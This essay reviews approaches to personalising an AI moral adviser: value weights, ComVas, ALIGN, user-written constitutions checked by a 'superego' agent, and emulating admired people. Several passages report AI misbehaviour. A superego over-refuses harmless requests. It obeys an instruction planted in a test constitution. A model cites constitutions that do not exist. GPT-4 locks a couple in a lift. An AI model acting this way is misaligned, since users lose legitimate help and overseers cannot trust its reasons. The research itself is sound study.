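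Pöyhönen criticises the earlier experiments for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, which may describe nobody in the group. In a later experiment that looked at individuals, splitting a value still changed people's weights, but it raised some and lowered others. A designer therefore can't correct for the effect by reducing the weight of every split value by the same amount.

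Even the range of numbers on the sliders can change the weights people end up with. Pöyhönen compares two standard ways of asking for weights. One starts by giving the least important value 10 points, and a person might then rate four values at 10, 20, 40 and 70. The other starts by giving the most important value 100 points, and the same person might go down in small steps to 90, 80 and 70. When the points are scaled to add up to 1, the top value has half the total under the first method and less than a third under the second.

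Words are no more reliable than numbers for setting weights. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, "strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 5 to 1 on one scale and 2.33 to 1 on another, yet people chose the phrase about equally often (22% and 18% of the time). People seem to use both words and numbers mainly to rank their values, while the additive rule treats the size of every difference between weights as meaningful.

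### What a weight measures

Someone who says salary is their most important goal in choosing a job still wouldn't take a worse job because it paid 10 Finnish marks more, as Pöyhönen points out. How much salary should count depends on how much the salaries differ. In the additive rule, a value's weight measures the importance of going from its worst level to its best, so the weight means little until someone has specified those levels.

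The UK Government gives the example of buying a family car. Most parents would call safety very important, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, safety should have little influence on which one they buy.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how a small difference in price can decide a choice between cars. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. A common practice is to stretch each scale so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 10. The cheapest car then wins with 7.0 points, against 4.1 and 3.0 for the others, although it is worst or joint worst on everything except price and saves the buyer at most $200.

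The same thing could happen to the woman. Suppose she now gives security a weight of 0.6 and loyalty 0.4, and her employer offers her partly paid leave. The leave raises the security score for keeping her father at home from 0.2 to 0.7, while the care home still scores 0.8. On the original scales, keeping him at home scores 0.78 overall and the care home 0.60. But if the software stretches both scales to run from 0 to 1, the care home scores 0.60 and home 0.40, because the stretching treats a small loss of income as seriously as losing everything.

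Decision analysts handle this problem with "swing weighting". The analyst describes the worst and best outcomes on offer for each value, then asks which swing from worst to best matters most. That value gets 100 points, and a value whose swing matters half as much gets 50. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1. The Government Analysis Function says that weighting criteria by how important they sound is not a valid approach. A settings page with sliders labelled "loyalty" and "security" would set weights that way, so under this guidance it would not be a valid way for British officials to compare policies.

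To weight her own values this way, the woman would imagine the worst outcome on both, in which her father goes into the care home and she loses her job anyway, and then choose which of the two she would undo. Undoing the broken promise would leave her with her father at home and no job, while undoing the job loss would leave her with a job and her father in care. These are the options she started with, so the choice meant to produce her weights is her original dilemma. Swing weighting is more useful with more options or more values, when a few answers can settle many comparisons.

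People also find it hard to take ranges into account. Monat reports experiments by Fischer that measured how far people adjusted their weights when the range of outcomes changed. A score of 1.0 means the correct adjustment and 0 means none. Direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 and swing weighting scored 0.62. In the car example, an adjustment of 0.62 would lower the weight on price from 0.7 to 0.51, when it should fall to 0.18. The cheapest car would still score highest, by 5.07 to 4.94.

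Monat's solution is to fix the scales instead of the weights. The ends of each scale are the best and worst outcomes the decision-maker can imagine or has experienced, regardless of which options are available. Monat thinks ordinary ratings of importance are then good enough. This would suit an AI moral adviser because users could set their weights once, whereas swing weighting requires new questions for every dilemma.

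But someone would have to define 0 and 1 for a value like loyalty. If 0 means abandoning her father completely, a good care home with daily visits surely deserves more than 0.3. Any loyalty score above 0.5 would make the care home the better option under her original weights.

### ComVas and ALIGN

Two research groups have built systems that let users select values for a language model. The first, ComVas, takes its list from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed to explain why people's moral judgments differ. The original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In American studies, liberals tend to rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives weight all five more equally. Haidt and colleagues later split fairness into equality and proportionality. If an adviser weighted all foundations equally, this split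 would raise fairness's share from one fifth to two sixths, or a third.

Padhi, Dognin and colleagues, in *ComVas* (2024), trained five copies of a language model, one for each moral foundation. For each foundation, they first built a classifier that rates how well a reply fits it, from 0 to 1, then trained a copy to write replies that the classifier rated highly. Another model combines the five replies into one answer, using the user's question and moral profile. The user also sees the separate replies, so she can compare, for example, advice based on care alone with advice based on loyalty alone.

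Padhi and colleagues describe the profile as a set of numbers showing how strongly a person holds each value, but in their worked example the user just selects care and fairness. The final model writes prose rather than adding up scores, so a value with twice the weight doesn't necessarily have twice the influence.

This kind of combination can lose important advice, as the worked example shows. The user's girlfriend has threatened to kill herself if he breaks up with her. The care model replies that he should always take such threats seriously, and the fairness model suggests a neutral third party, such as a therapist. The combined answer opens by telling him to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. It still suggests a therapist but leaves out the warning to take the threat seriously. Most people who had selected care would want that warning kept.

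The researchers tested ComVas by measuring how many words and phrases its answers shared with human-written replies in a collection of moral conversations. It scored higher than the four alternatives they tried. But two answers can share most of their words and still give opposite advice, and they report no study of whether users thought the answers reflected their values.

The second system has a stricter test but even simpler settings. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) lets a user choose one attribute and set it to high or low. It then adds a matching instruction to the language model's prompt. The six attributes for emergency medicine are fairness, utilitarianism, risk aversion, following protocol, continuing with current patients, and "moral desert", which means favouring patients who have behaved well.

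In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. The model chooses to treat the thief first when no attribute is set, but when moral desert is set to high, it chooses the other person and cites that person's "moral merit".

Ravichandran and colleagues tested four language models on such scenarios and counted how often their choices matched the selected attribute. Without the instruction, the choices matched about half the time, presumably because a model that ignores the setting gives the same answer for high and low, which is correct for one of the two. With the instruction, the models' averages rose to between 66% and 75%. Kaleido, a model that estimates which values bear on a choice, scored 81% to 83%, but only 50% on fairness.

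They also tried to match the survey answers of people from particular regions, income groups and education levels. The averages rose by only 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points, but this is weak evidence about AI moral advisers, since a person's income is not one of their values. All these models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and the results don't show whether current models respond to finer settings than high and low.

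The names of the attributes need as much care as the settings. In ALIGN, fairness means treating people alike regardless of their past behaviour. For Ross, justice meant treating people as their past behaviour deserves, which is closer to what ALIGN calls moral desert. A user who understands fairness as Ross understood justice and sets it to high would get roughly the opposite of what she wanted.

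Neither system could do the calculation the woman needs. ComVas counts keeping promises to one's group as part of loyalty, but none of its five values covers her own livelihood, unless she counts it as care for herself. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that ALIGN handles only one attribute at a time. Even if they added loyalty and security to its list, she could choose only one of them, so she couldn't tell the system how much each should count when they conflict.

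## Choosing or writing a constitution

If the woman thinks the importance of her promise "depends", she can write down what it depends on. A constitution is written in ordinary language, so it can contain a rule ("I keep my promises"), an exception ("unless the other person releases me"), a priority between two rules, or the context in which a value applies. Genet doesn't allow exceptions. No set of weights on MedEthEx's scores could reproduce the ethicists' verdicts, but the rule MedEthEx learned can be stated in one English sentence.

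A constitution can also give reasons. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a forum post about Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, argues that explanations should help a capable model apply the text to situations it doesn't cover. If the woman adds that she made the promise because her father was afraid of dying among strangers, an adviser could look for a care home where he already has friends.

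Other people can read the text too. Her father might object that she has described the promise wrongly, and her sister might think one of the exceptions is too generous. They would find much less to argue with in a pair of weights.

Constitutions began as a way for developers to train models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, in 2022, had a model criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, then trained it on the results. A user's constitution usually takes effect after training, when the software adds it to the model's instructions or has a second model check the output against it.

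### The superego agent

Watson and colleagues call the second model in their prototype a "superego", after Freud's term for the conscience. If one agent searches the web for something to buy and another pays for it, the superego checks the choice before the second agent pays. The procedure has five steps:

1. The user selects one or more "Creed Constitutions" and sets their adherence levels, from 1 (a "gentle suggestion") to 5 (an "absolute mandate").
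2. The working agent proposes an action.
3. The superego compares the action with every rule in the universal ethical floor. A single violation blocks the action.
4. If the action passes, the superego compares it with each rule in the user's constitutions, taking the adherence levels into account, and lists any violations.
5. If there are none, the action goes ahead. If it violates a level-5 rule, the superego blocks it. If the guidance is ambiguous or conflicting, the superego asks the user. In all other cases, it suggests an alternative that complies.

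Watson and colleagues tested the superego on two benchmarks. HarmBench includes prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for agents to carry out, such as fraud and harassment, and some harmless ones.

| Measure | Model | Without superego | With superego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (HarmBench) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | about 12% | about 2% |
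| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| | GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.025% |
| Harmful requests refused (AgentHarm) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 99.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | 100%; 96.6% after revision |
| Harmless requests refused (AgentHarm) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 5% | about 75%; about 50% after revision |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | about 2.3% | 52.3%; 2.27% after revision |

The two best figures for Claude Sonnet 4 come from different versions of the superego. An earlier version refused every harmful request, and later revisions made it refuse fewer harmless ones.

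More importantly, all these tests used only the ethical floor and no user's creed. They measure whether the system refuses harmful requests. Watson and colleagues describe a planned experiment in which a shopping agent buys groceries for someone with a severe nut allergy, but report no results. So this work doesn't show how reliably the vegan constitution produces vegan plans. The results are even less relevant to the woman, since all three of her options are legal and common and the floor should allow any of them.

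### What adherence level 3 means

Watson and colleagues describe levels 3 and 4 as "strong recommendations". That could mean at least three things. Take a vegan constitution at level 3:

- **Fewer cases.** The rule covers meals but not shampoo.
- **More exceptions.** The rule covers everything, but the user may eat mussels or buy second-hand leather.
- **A weaker push.** The rule always counts, but a much lower price can outweigh it.

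These readings could lead to different advice for the woman. Suppose she sets "I keep my promises to my family" to level 3. If that means the rule applies in fewer cases, it might cover only serious promises, but the one to her father is clearly serious, so she still has to keep it. If it means the rule has more exceptions, an unforeseen illness might excuse her, whatever her job is worth. If it means the rule counts for less against other considerations, the answer depends on how much she would lose, and the adherence level works as a value weight.

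The published procedure attaches a fixed consequence only to level 5. For lower levels, the superego receives the level along with the rule and must interpret the number. The sample vegan constitution doesn't define the levels either, but if the user hasn't chosen one, it tells the superego to assume level 3 or ask.

There is some evidence on what users think such a setting does. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning tool that turns a user's request into a list of rules, each with a strictness slider that goes up to 100%. GPT-4 writes a plan, and a separate program checks it against the rules. Twelve people tried the tool on tasks such as organising a busy week or cooking for a dinner party.

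The slider mainly set how likely the program was to check a rule. At 100%, a plan that broke the rule was invalid. At lower settings, the program reported any violation it found but still accepted the plan.

Participants understood the sliders differently from how they were intended. Some used them to tell the system their priorities. One, who was planning how to escort members of a quarrelling family through a hospital, set the slider to 70% for the rule that nobody should travel alone and described this as a negotiation. Six people raised the percentages for rules that GPT-4 kept breaking, apparently to emphasise them. Four said they didn't know what the percentages did.

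People still rated the full tool as more useful than a version without sliders, and Lee and colleagues conclude that rough priorities were precise enough for most participants. Rough priorities may be fine for planning a dinner party, where a bad plan is easy to spot. But someone who sets a moral rule to 70% so that it will bend a little would probably be upset to learn that the software sometimes ignores it.

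The woman could avoid the problem by replacing the number with words, such as "I keep this promise unless it would cost me my only income". That gives the adviser far more information than a 3. Adherence levels make more sense for ready-made constitutions, whose users want a quick way to be less strict than the author.

### Four lines, two readings

Suppose she writes this:

1. I keep the promises I make to my family.
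2. I may break a promise if keeping it would do serious harm.
3. When my family's needs conflict with my own interests, my family comes first.
4. I live this way because people who depend on me must be able to trust me.

The text has a rule, an exception, a priority and a reason. Most people would understand it without help, but it supports opposite pieces of advice.

On one reading, "serious harm" means injury, illness or danger, so losing a job doesn't count. It is a setback to her own interests, and line 3 puts her father first. He depends on her and trusted her word, so on this reading she should keep him at home.

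On the other reading, losing her only income is a serious harm, so the exception in line 2 applies. Line 3 is about needs, and her father needs competent care but only wants to stay at home. He also can't depend on a daughter who can't pay the rent. So she should move him to the care home.

Both readings are fair. The woman might not know which one she meant, because she may never have had to decide whether losing a job counts as serious harm.

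### Who interprets the text

The main objection to constitutions is that the model interprets whatever the user leaves undecided, so its reading of her words determines the advice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the researchers behind Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, conceding this point. After trying a single broad principle, doing what is good for humanity, they wrote that it leaves the interpretation to the AI systems themselves. They expected that interpretation to vary by language and era.

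More specific rules can also go wrong. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. They told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and then that a couple had got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 locked the couple in the lift to keep them safe. When they said that some time had passed, it let the couple out because holding them longer might do more harm than good.

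He and colleagues also measured how often models disagree about whether a rule has been followed. They asked five language models whether the chatbot's answers in about 1,000 real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's earlier constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, including a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them.

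These numbers probably overstate the problem for users. A single dissenter among five counted as disagreement, and many of the rules have little to do with an ordinary chat. Models could disagree about whether a reply about a spreadsheet "clearly" recognises a right to universal equality, yet agree on every case where equality is at stake. The models were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. But the woman's four lines are ambiguous to people too, so a better model wouldn't remove the problem.

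The models mostly chose broad readings over narrow ones, though this varied by rule. Even if they always chose broad readings, that wouldn't settle her case, because a broad reading of line 1 favours keeping her father at home, while a broad reading of line 2 favours the care home.

The best reply is that the model can show its interpretation and the user can correct it. The adviser might tell her that it counted the loss of her only income as serious harm. If she disagrees, she can add that losing a job counts only if she couldn't find another. An adviser could also try several interpretations itself, as an analyst tries different weights, and ask her only if they lead to different advice.

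Amendments seem to work. Watson and colleagues got the superego to refuse fewer harmless requests with Claude Sonnet 4 by making two main plain-language revisions to the ethical floor. One addition told the superego to assume that users with access to an account are allowed to use it. A study by He and colleagues found that rewriting ambiguous rules made judgments more consistent. Giving all five models the same instructions for interpreting a rule also helped, although for some rules only a few of the instructions tested made a difference.

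However, five models could agree on a reading the woman would reject, so consistency isn't quite what she wants. No amendment ends the process, either. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also quotes, pointed out that rules of interpretation use general terms that also need interpreting. Hart accepted that such rules can reduce uncertainty, and that may be enough for a person with one decision to make. She needs to settle what "serious harm" means for her job and her father, and can leave the rest vague.

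The reply also assumes that a model used the reading it reports, which isn't always true. In one of Watson and colleagues' early experiments, a model planned a picnic under 28 constitutions at once. It referred to only a few of them and justified its choices by citing a "Rawlsian" and a "Trauma-Aware" constitution, neither of which existed.

### Stacked constitutions

Few people would want 28 constitutions, but two or three would be normal. Watson and colleagues give the example of combining a vegan constitution with a religious one that forbids work and travel on a holy day, and these would seldom conflict. The woman might combine a text on family duties with one on financial independence, which would conflict immediately.

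Suppose she sets both to level 5. Keeping her father at home violates the second constitution, and the care home violates the first. The part-time compromise breaks part of the promise and cuts her pay, so it may well violate both. In the published procedure, the superego checks for level-5 violations before it checks for conflicting guidance, so it would block all her options without asking her which constitution matters more. Watson and colleagues presumably don't intend this, because they write elsewhere that the system should ask the user about serious dilemmas.

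They considered giving priority to the constitution with the higher adherence level, or to the one higher on the list, but rejected both ideas because a trivial breach of one text may matter less than a grave breach of another. Their alternative, still "under theoretical development", gives each constitution a weight. The software would multiply the severity of each violation by the weight of the constitution violated, then choose the action with the lowest total. This has the same difficulties as value weights, including who decides how severe it is to break a promise to one's father.

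A single text can also contradict itself. *Constitutional AI Alignment* compares a model given such a text to a supreme court, which has to resolve the conflict in the spirit of the whole document, and recommends stating which ideas take precedence. Someone writing one constitution can do this, as the woman did in line 3, but the writers of two separate constitutions can't, because neither knew that she would adopt the other's.

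### Picking a text or writing one

Watson and colleagues built a prototype marketplace where users can publish constitutions, adopt other people's, or copy and edit them ("forking"). Picking a ready-made constitution takes a minute, and its author may have thought about cases that a beginner would miss. Ready-made constitutions suit people who want to follow an existing code, such as Jewish dietary law. They can also state a single ethical theory, and researchers have trained models on such texts.

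But users may not read the constitutions they adopt. Watson and colleagues planted an instruction in a test constitution for the superego to override requests on a certain topic and have the agent write a poem about trees. The superego followed the instruction at first, and began to refuse only after users had activated it repeatedly. An author with worse intentions could insert a preference for one company's care homes. The planned safeguards are the ethical floor, user ratings and a way to flag bad constitutions. The floor probably wouldn't catch such a preference, because recommending a particular care home isn't harmful in itself.

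People who write their own constitution at least know what is in it, but they may not write much. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses a language model to split people's constitutions for AI into separate principles, and the examples in its instructions are about a sentence long. One reads "I expect AI systems to be honest and accurate." The model is supposed to split this into two principles, and the second includes acknowledging uncertainty, which the writer never mentioned. These writers were describing how an AI should behave, so they had no reason to include their views on promises or parents. Still, someone starting from a blank page might write just as little, and the model would then have to supply nearly everything.

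The woman would probably do best to copy a text about family duties and edit it. Reading someone else's rules would lead her to questions she hadn't considered, such as whether her father can release her from the promise. She would have to read closely, though, because an author with three siblings might assume that someone else can always take a turn.

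## Naming a person to emulate

The woman's four-line constitution doesn't settle whether losing a job is a "serious harm", but she may know someone whose judgment on it she would trust. If an adviser could imitate that person, it would have some guidance in cases the constitution doesn't settle.

People already use others as moral guides without software. Christians ask what Jesus would do, and many people ask what their grandmother would have said. Naming a person to emulate takes no philosophical training, and the user doesn't have to divide her ethics into rules or values first.

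A person also shows how values combine. In the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings, two students ask whether they should act at once on what they have learned. Confucius tells one to consult his father and elder brothers first and the other to go ahead. When a third student asks why, Confucius explains that the first is too bold and the second hangs back. His answers could be turned into a rule about bold and timid students, but he didn't need one. A user who names Confucius gets many such judgments without spelling any of them out.

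Admiration can also move people to act. *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education* (Han, 2024) cites experiments in which people who had watched morally admirable behaviour became more eager to help others or donate. Han also distinguishes imitating someone, which means copying what they did, from emulating them, which means working out the approach behind their actions and applying it in new situations. A moral adviser has to emulate. Imitating the woman's aunt, who nursed both her parents at home, would mean keeping the father at home whatever the circumstances.

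### "Persons like that"

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski has built a moral theory on admired people. *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (Zagzebski, 2013) starts from how words like "gold" work. People could talk about gold for thousands of years before they knew its atomic structure because "gold" meant whatever was the same element as *that*, where "that" was a sample they could point to. In the same way, Zagzebski says, good persons are "persons like that", and people pick them out by admiring them. Nobody has to know beforehand what makes them good, though stories and psychological research can help to find that out later.

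Other moral terms then get their meaning from these people. Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, quoted in a review by Birondo (2017), defines a duty as, roughly, an act that people with practical wisdom would judge to be the only option in the circumstances. They would feel guilty if they didn't do it, and would blame others who didn't.

Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), a central idea in virtue ethics, is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and people acquire it mostly through experience. Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness, at the point a practically wise person would choose. He also advised listening to experienced people even when they can't prove what they say, because experience has taught them to judge well. Probably the best argument for an exemplar adviser is that some moral knowledge may exist only as a skill, in which case nobody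 can enter it as weights or rules, but a user can still name a person who has it.

Advising people isn't the theory's main purpose, though. Zagzebski compares a comprehensive moral theory to a map of the world, which helps people understand the whole but not find their way across town. A GPS may be more efficient for directions, and people would want a manual for moral decisions. An AI moral adviser is much closer to the GPS. In *Review Essay*, Wilson and Watson doubt that the theory works well as a practical guide to moral development.

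The comparison with gold has a weakness too. All gold atoms have 79 protons, so it doesn't matter which sample somebody points at, but admired people may not share any such structure. One user might name a soldier and another a pacifist, and the two advisers would give conflicting advice about war.

### Several mentors instead of one oracle

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose using such disagreement through a set of "AI mentors", each trained in a different wisdom tradition. The mentors might include virtual versions of Socrates, Confucius, the Stoic philosopher Epictetus and some modern thinkers. They would argue with the user and perhaps with each other. Volkman and Gabriels compare each mentor to an interactive book, and the user to the co-author and editor of the resulting conversation.

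They prefer this to a single oracle for three reasons. People could check the oracle's moral answers only if they already knew the right ones, and they don't. People who relied on it would also get out of practice at moral judgment and become worse at noticing its mistakes. Finally, moral understanding has developed through argument between people with different outlooks, much as scientists favour their own hypotheses and depend on rivals to find the flaws.

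Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, defends SocrAI, an assistant that questions users to help them deliberate, without taking sides. Volkman and Gabriels object to this neutrality too, arguing that the real Socrates had a point of view.

The mentors are meant to improve the user's own judgment, which may not help the woman much this month. A virtual Epictetus might tell her that she can't control whether her employer keeps her on, but can control how she behaves as a daughter. A virtual Bentham would ask how unhappy each option would make everybody. She might learn a lot from their disagreement and still not know what to tell her employer. Volkman and Gabriels accept that the conversation may leave the user puzzled and that their system could make moral improvement harder. They think making things harder is a philosopher's job. That seems right for a seminar,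 but someone about to lose her income could reasonably want more help with her decision. She could let one mentor have the final say, but then she would be back to naming a single person.

Somebody also has to choose the panel, and Zohny's ventilator debates suggest that the choice can matter. Volkman and Gabriels say that whether arguing with AI mentors makes people wiser is an empirical question, and they report no test of it.

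### King's letter and the escaped prisoner

An early demonstration suggests that an admired person's writing can change a model's moral advice. Han (2023), in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, gave ChatGPT a standard dilemma from moral psychology. A man who escaped from prison has lived for years as a model citizen under the name Thompson. A former neighbour, Mrs Jones, recognises him and must decide whether to report him to the police.

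ChatGPT said that Mrs Jones should report him, citing reasons such as upholding the law and fairness. Han then asked it to read Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail", a defence of breaking unjust laws, and to draw moral lessons from it. ChatGPT listed lessons about fighting injustice and civil disobedience. When Han asked it to reconsider the dilemma in light of these lessons, it said that Mrs Jones should not report him, citing reasons including rehabilitation, the possible benefits to the community and a balance between justice and mercy.

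The letter doesn't mention Thompson, so ChatGPT applied a text to a case outside it. But this was one conversation with the free version of ChatGPT from May 2023, and Han calls the evidence rudimentary. The test didn't include a comparison with a different text, such as an essay in praise of obeying the law, or with asking the question twice. Telling a model to consider lessons about injustice and then asking again also hints fairly strongly that it should change its answer. The size of the change is a little unclear too. *Research suggests AI could help teach ethics* (Nelson, 2024), a news item from Han's university, reports only that the new answer allowed for the possibility of unjust imprisonment.

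The second answer may not be what King would have said, either. In the letter, which he wrote in a cell, King said that a person who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and accept the penalty. Thompson ran away and changed his name. King might have first asked whether the conviction was just and, if it was, told Thompson to give himself up. ChatGPT may have picked up a general impression that King was on the side of prisoners, but a user who named King as her exemplar would want an answer based on more than that.

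### How closely models imitate a philosopher

The best-known test of imitation involved Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3, an early language model, further on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting one answer to each from Dennett and four answers to each from the model. Participants had to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

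Twenty-five experts on Dennett were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Ordinary readers did little better than guessing. In an earlier paper from the project, *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) had predicted that professional philosophers would be right more than 80% of the time.

This shows that the model could sound like Dennett, but not that it agreed with him. One of its answers, about animal suffering, was very unlike anything he believed. In a clearer example from the earlier paper, Strasser and colleagues asked a model four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have "phenomenal consciousness", which roughly means felt experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. None made the point the researchers would have expected from Dennett, which is that machines could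 be conscious in principle but the phrase is misleading.

Dennett was also unusually easy to imitate. About half of his publications came to nearly two million words, and the questions were about subjects he worked on. Most people whom users might name have written far less, and little about topics such as care homes.

Newer models surely imitate people better than GPT-3 does, but most newer tests measure how good a model's answers are, not how closely they resemble a particular person's. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports two comparisons with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the newspaper's Ethicist column. In one, students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online saw no significant difference in value between his advice and GPT-4's. In the other, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy,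 thoughtful and correct than his.

A user who had named Appiah might be happy with such advice, but Appiah wouldn't necessarily have given it to her. If readers could tell that it was better than his, it presumably differed from his.

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions* (2025) reports that, over three years of blind reviews, AI-written philosophy came to score higher on several measures of quality than the average work of professors and people with philosophy PhDs. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, still relies on the Dennett study when discussing the imitation of a named philosopher. There seems to be no comparable test of a current model.

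### Whom to admire, and for what

Even a perfect imitation is only as good as the person chosen, and choosing well already takes moral judgment. According to Birondo, Zagzebski answers that people should trust admiration that survives reflection over time. Birondo thinks this is right in general but worries about cultures that admire different people, since a "cosmic Gallup poll" can't settle who is admirable.

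That worry matters less for an adviser meant to follow one user's ethics. Judging people may also be easier than judging dilemmas, because a life offers much more evidence than a single choice. Similarly, a weak chess player can usually tell who the strong players are. But chess players can be judged by the games they win, and there is no comparable measure of moral goodness, so it is easier to misjudge how good someone is.

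Zagzebski's own book shows how easily this can happen. Its three exemplars are a hero, a saint and a sage. The saint is Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020, less than three years after the book came out, L'Arche announced that an inquiry had found that Vanier had manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women. The public record misled Zagzebski even though she had thought about admiration for years, and Vanier's books would have misled an adviser trained on them too.

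Some users might not mind if they admire only the books. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2025), in *Exploring LLM chatbots as potential guides to virtue ethics*, recall that the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard was so tired of hypocritical priests that he imagined replacing them with machines that delivered sermons. A model trained on Vanier's writings is a bit like such a machine, because it can repeat what he preached without doing what he did. But a user who wanted to live as Vanier did would be badly mistaken about how he lived.

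The hero, Leopold Socha, is a more complicated case. He was a Polish sewer inspector and former thief who risked his life to hide Jews from the Nazis in the sewers for months. According to Birondo, he began for money and also hoped to make up for his past sins. Zagzebski thinks people will still admire him on reflection, at least for his courage.

So one remedy is to let users say what they admire somebody for. "Socha's courage" leaves out the thefts, and "Dennett's later work" avoids a mixture of views that he held decades apart. But this gives up part of what made a person attractive as a choice. If the woman tells the adviser to copy only her aunt's patience, she has more or less picked the value "patience" from a list. She no longer learns how her aunt balanced patience against money or sleep. (Removing a single opinion from a person's outlook has its own difficulties.)

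Another remedy is to name several people. If three people the woman admires would all tell her to accept the care home, that is better evidence than the advice of one. It would be better still if they weren't all like her, because she chose them and they may well share her blind spots.

Exemplars can also be too unlike the user. Grigoletto (2018) asks whether ordinary people can follow heroes and saints, and distinguishes strictly emulating them from drawing inferences from their example. A case discussed by the philosopher Michael Smith shows how strict emulation can go wrong. A squash player who has just lost badly is so angry that he will hit the winner with his racket if he goes over to shake hands. He should leave the court, even though a better person would shake the winner's hand.

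The better question is therefore what the exemplar would *advise* the user to do. A very patient person might nurse her own father for ten years and still tell an exhausted niece not to do the same. This question is harder for software to answer, because biographies mostly describe what people did, and much less often what they told weaker or poorer people to do. Letters and advice columns would be more useful, where they exist.

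### Speaking in somebody's name

Dennett gave the researchers access to his work, and they shared sample outputs only with his permission. Strasser and colleagues point out that dead authors can't give permission, and it is unclear how much control heirs should have if they own the copyright. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can now ask him about new uses of his model.

Living people can object to being emulated. One of the researchers in the Appiah comparisons told Scientific American that GPT-4 had learned "to pretend to be Dr. Appiah", who did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If an adviser using Appiah's name told thousands of people to put their parents in care, Appiah might think the advice was wrong, and some of those people's relatives might blame him for it.

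Strasser and colleagues want developers to make clear that such a model will sometimes say things very different from what the author would have said. They also worry that inexperienced users will rely on it too much. A label would help with both problems, but it wouldn't give Appiah a say in whether he is imitated. A cautious designer could offer only people who have agreed and authors who died long ago. That would rule out most of the people users know personally, who may be the ones they most want to imitate.

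### Confucius and the aunt

Suppose the woman names Confucius, who is the sage in Zagzebski's book. The adviser would have the *Analects*, which his followers compiled, and about two thousand years of commentary. In one of several passages that bear on her case, Confucius complains that people think they are good children if they feed their parents, when they also feed their dogs and horses. He says reverence is what matters, so it isn't enough for the care home to be competent.

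He is less strict about promises than she might expect. When a student asks him what makes a man worthy of public office, he ranks men who always keep their word third, behind men whose relatives call them good sons.

The most relevant passage says that a son who disagrees with his parents should argue with them gently and stay respectful if they won't listen. Many translations add that he should not disobey them, but in the Victorian translator James Legge's version he should "not abandon his purpose". The first version implies that the woman should raise the subject of the care home kindly and drop it if her father refuses, while Legge's implies that she should keep trying to persuade him. She would probably never know that the advice depended on which translation the software used.

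Confucius also spoke mainly to men, in a society where other household members would have done most of the nursing. He left no advice for a daughter who would lose her only income, so a good adviser would tell her that it was guessing on this point.

Now suppose she names her aunt. The adviser has only what she types in, which might be "She nursed both her parents at home and never complained." From this it would probably conclude that the aunt would keep the father at home. But the woman may have been a child at the time. Her aunt may have had a husband with a steady wage, or parents who slept through the night, and she may have complained to other people. The adviser would be presenting the woman's own impression as her aunt's judgment, which could easily make her feel guiltier without telling her anything new.

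The adviser could do better by asking who paid the rent, how long it went on, and what exactly the woman admires. If she admires her aunt for never treating her parents as a burden, she could live up to that with the part-time compromise, or even by visiting a care home every day. But if she admires her aunt for keeping her word however hard that was, only keeping him at home would do.

If the aunt is still alive, the woman should probably just ring her. Her aunt might say she would do it all again, or that she wouldn't wish it on anyone.

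## Can values be weighed on one scale?

With a weight of 0.6 on loyalty and 0.4 on security, an adviser treats a point of loyalty as worth one and a half points of security. The woman in the care-home case might object that no such exchange rate exists. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- **Values share a unit.** One unit measures both loyalty and security, as metres measure both height and width.
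- **Options have a ranking.** One option is better than the other or they are equally good, whether or not any unit measures them.
- **Some options have no ranking.** Neither is better, and they aren't equally good either.

Philosophers call values that share a unit "commensurable". The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, traces the idea to a Greek discovery about squares. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal. But the diagonal is obviously longer, so things can have a ranking without a common unit. In the same way, Chang says, giving a bonus to Oxfam could be morally better than buying a car with it even if no unit measures both. (Some writers use "incommensurable" for options that have no ranking at all, which causes a lot of confusion.)

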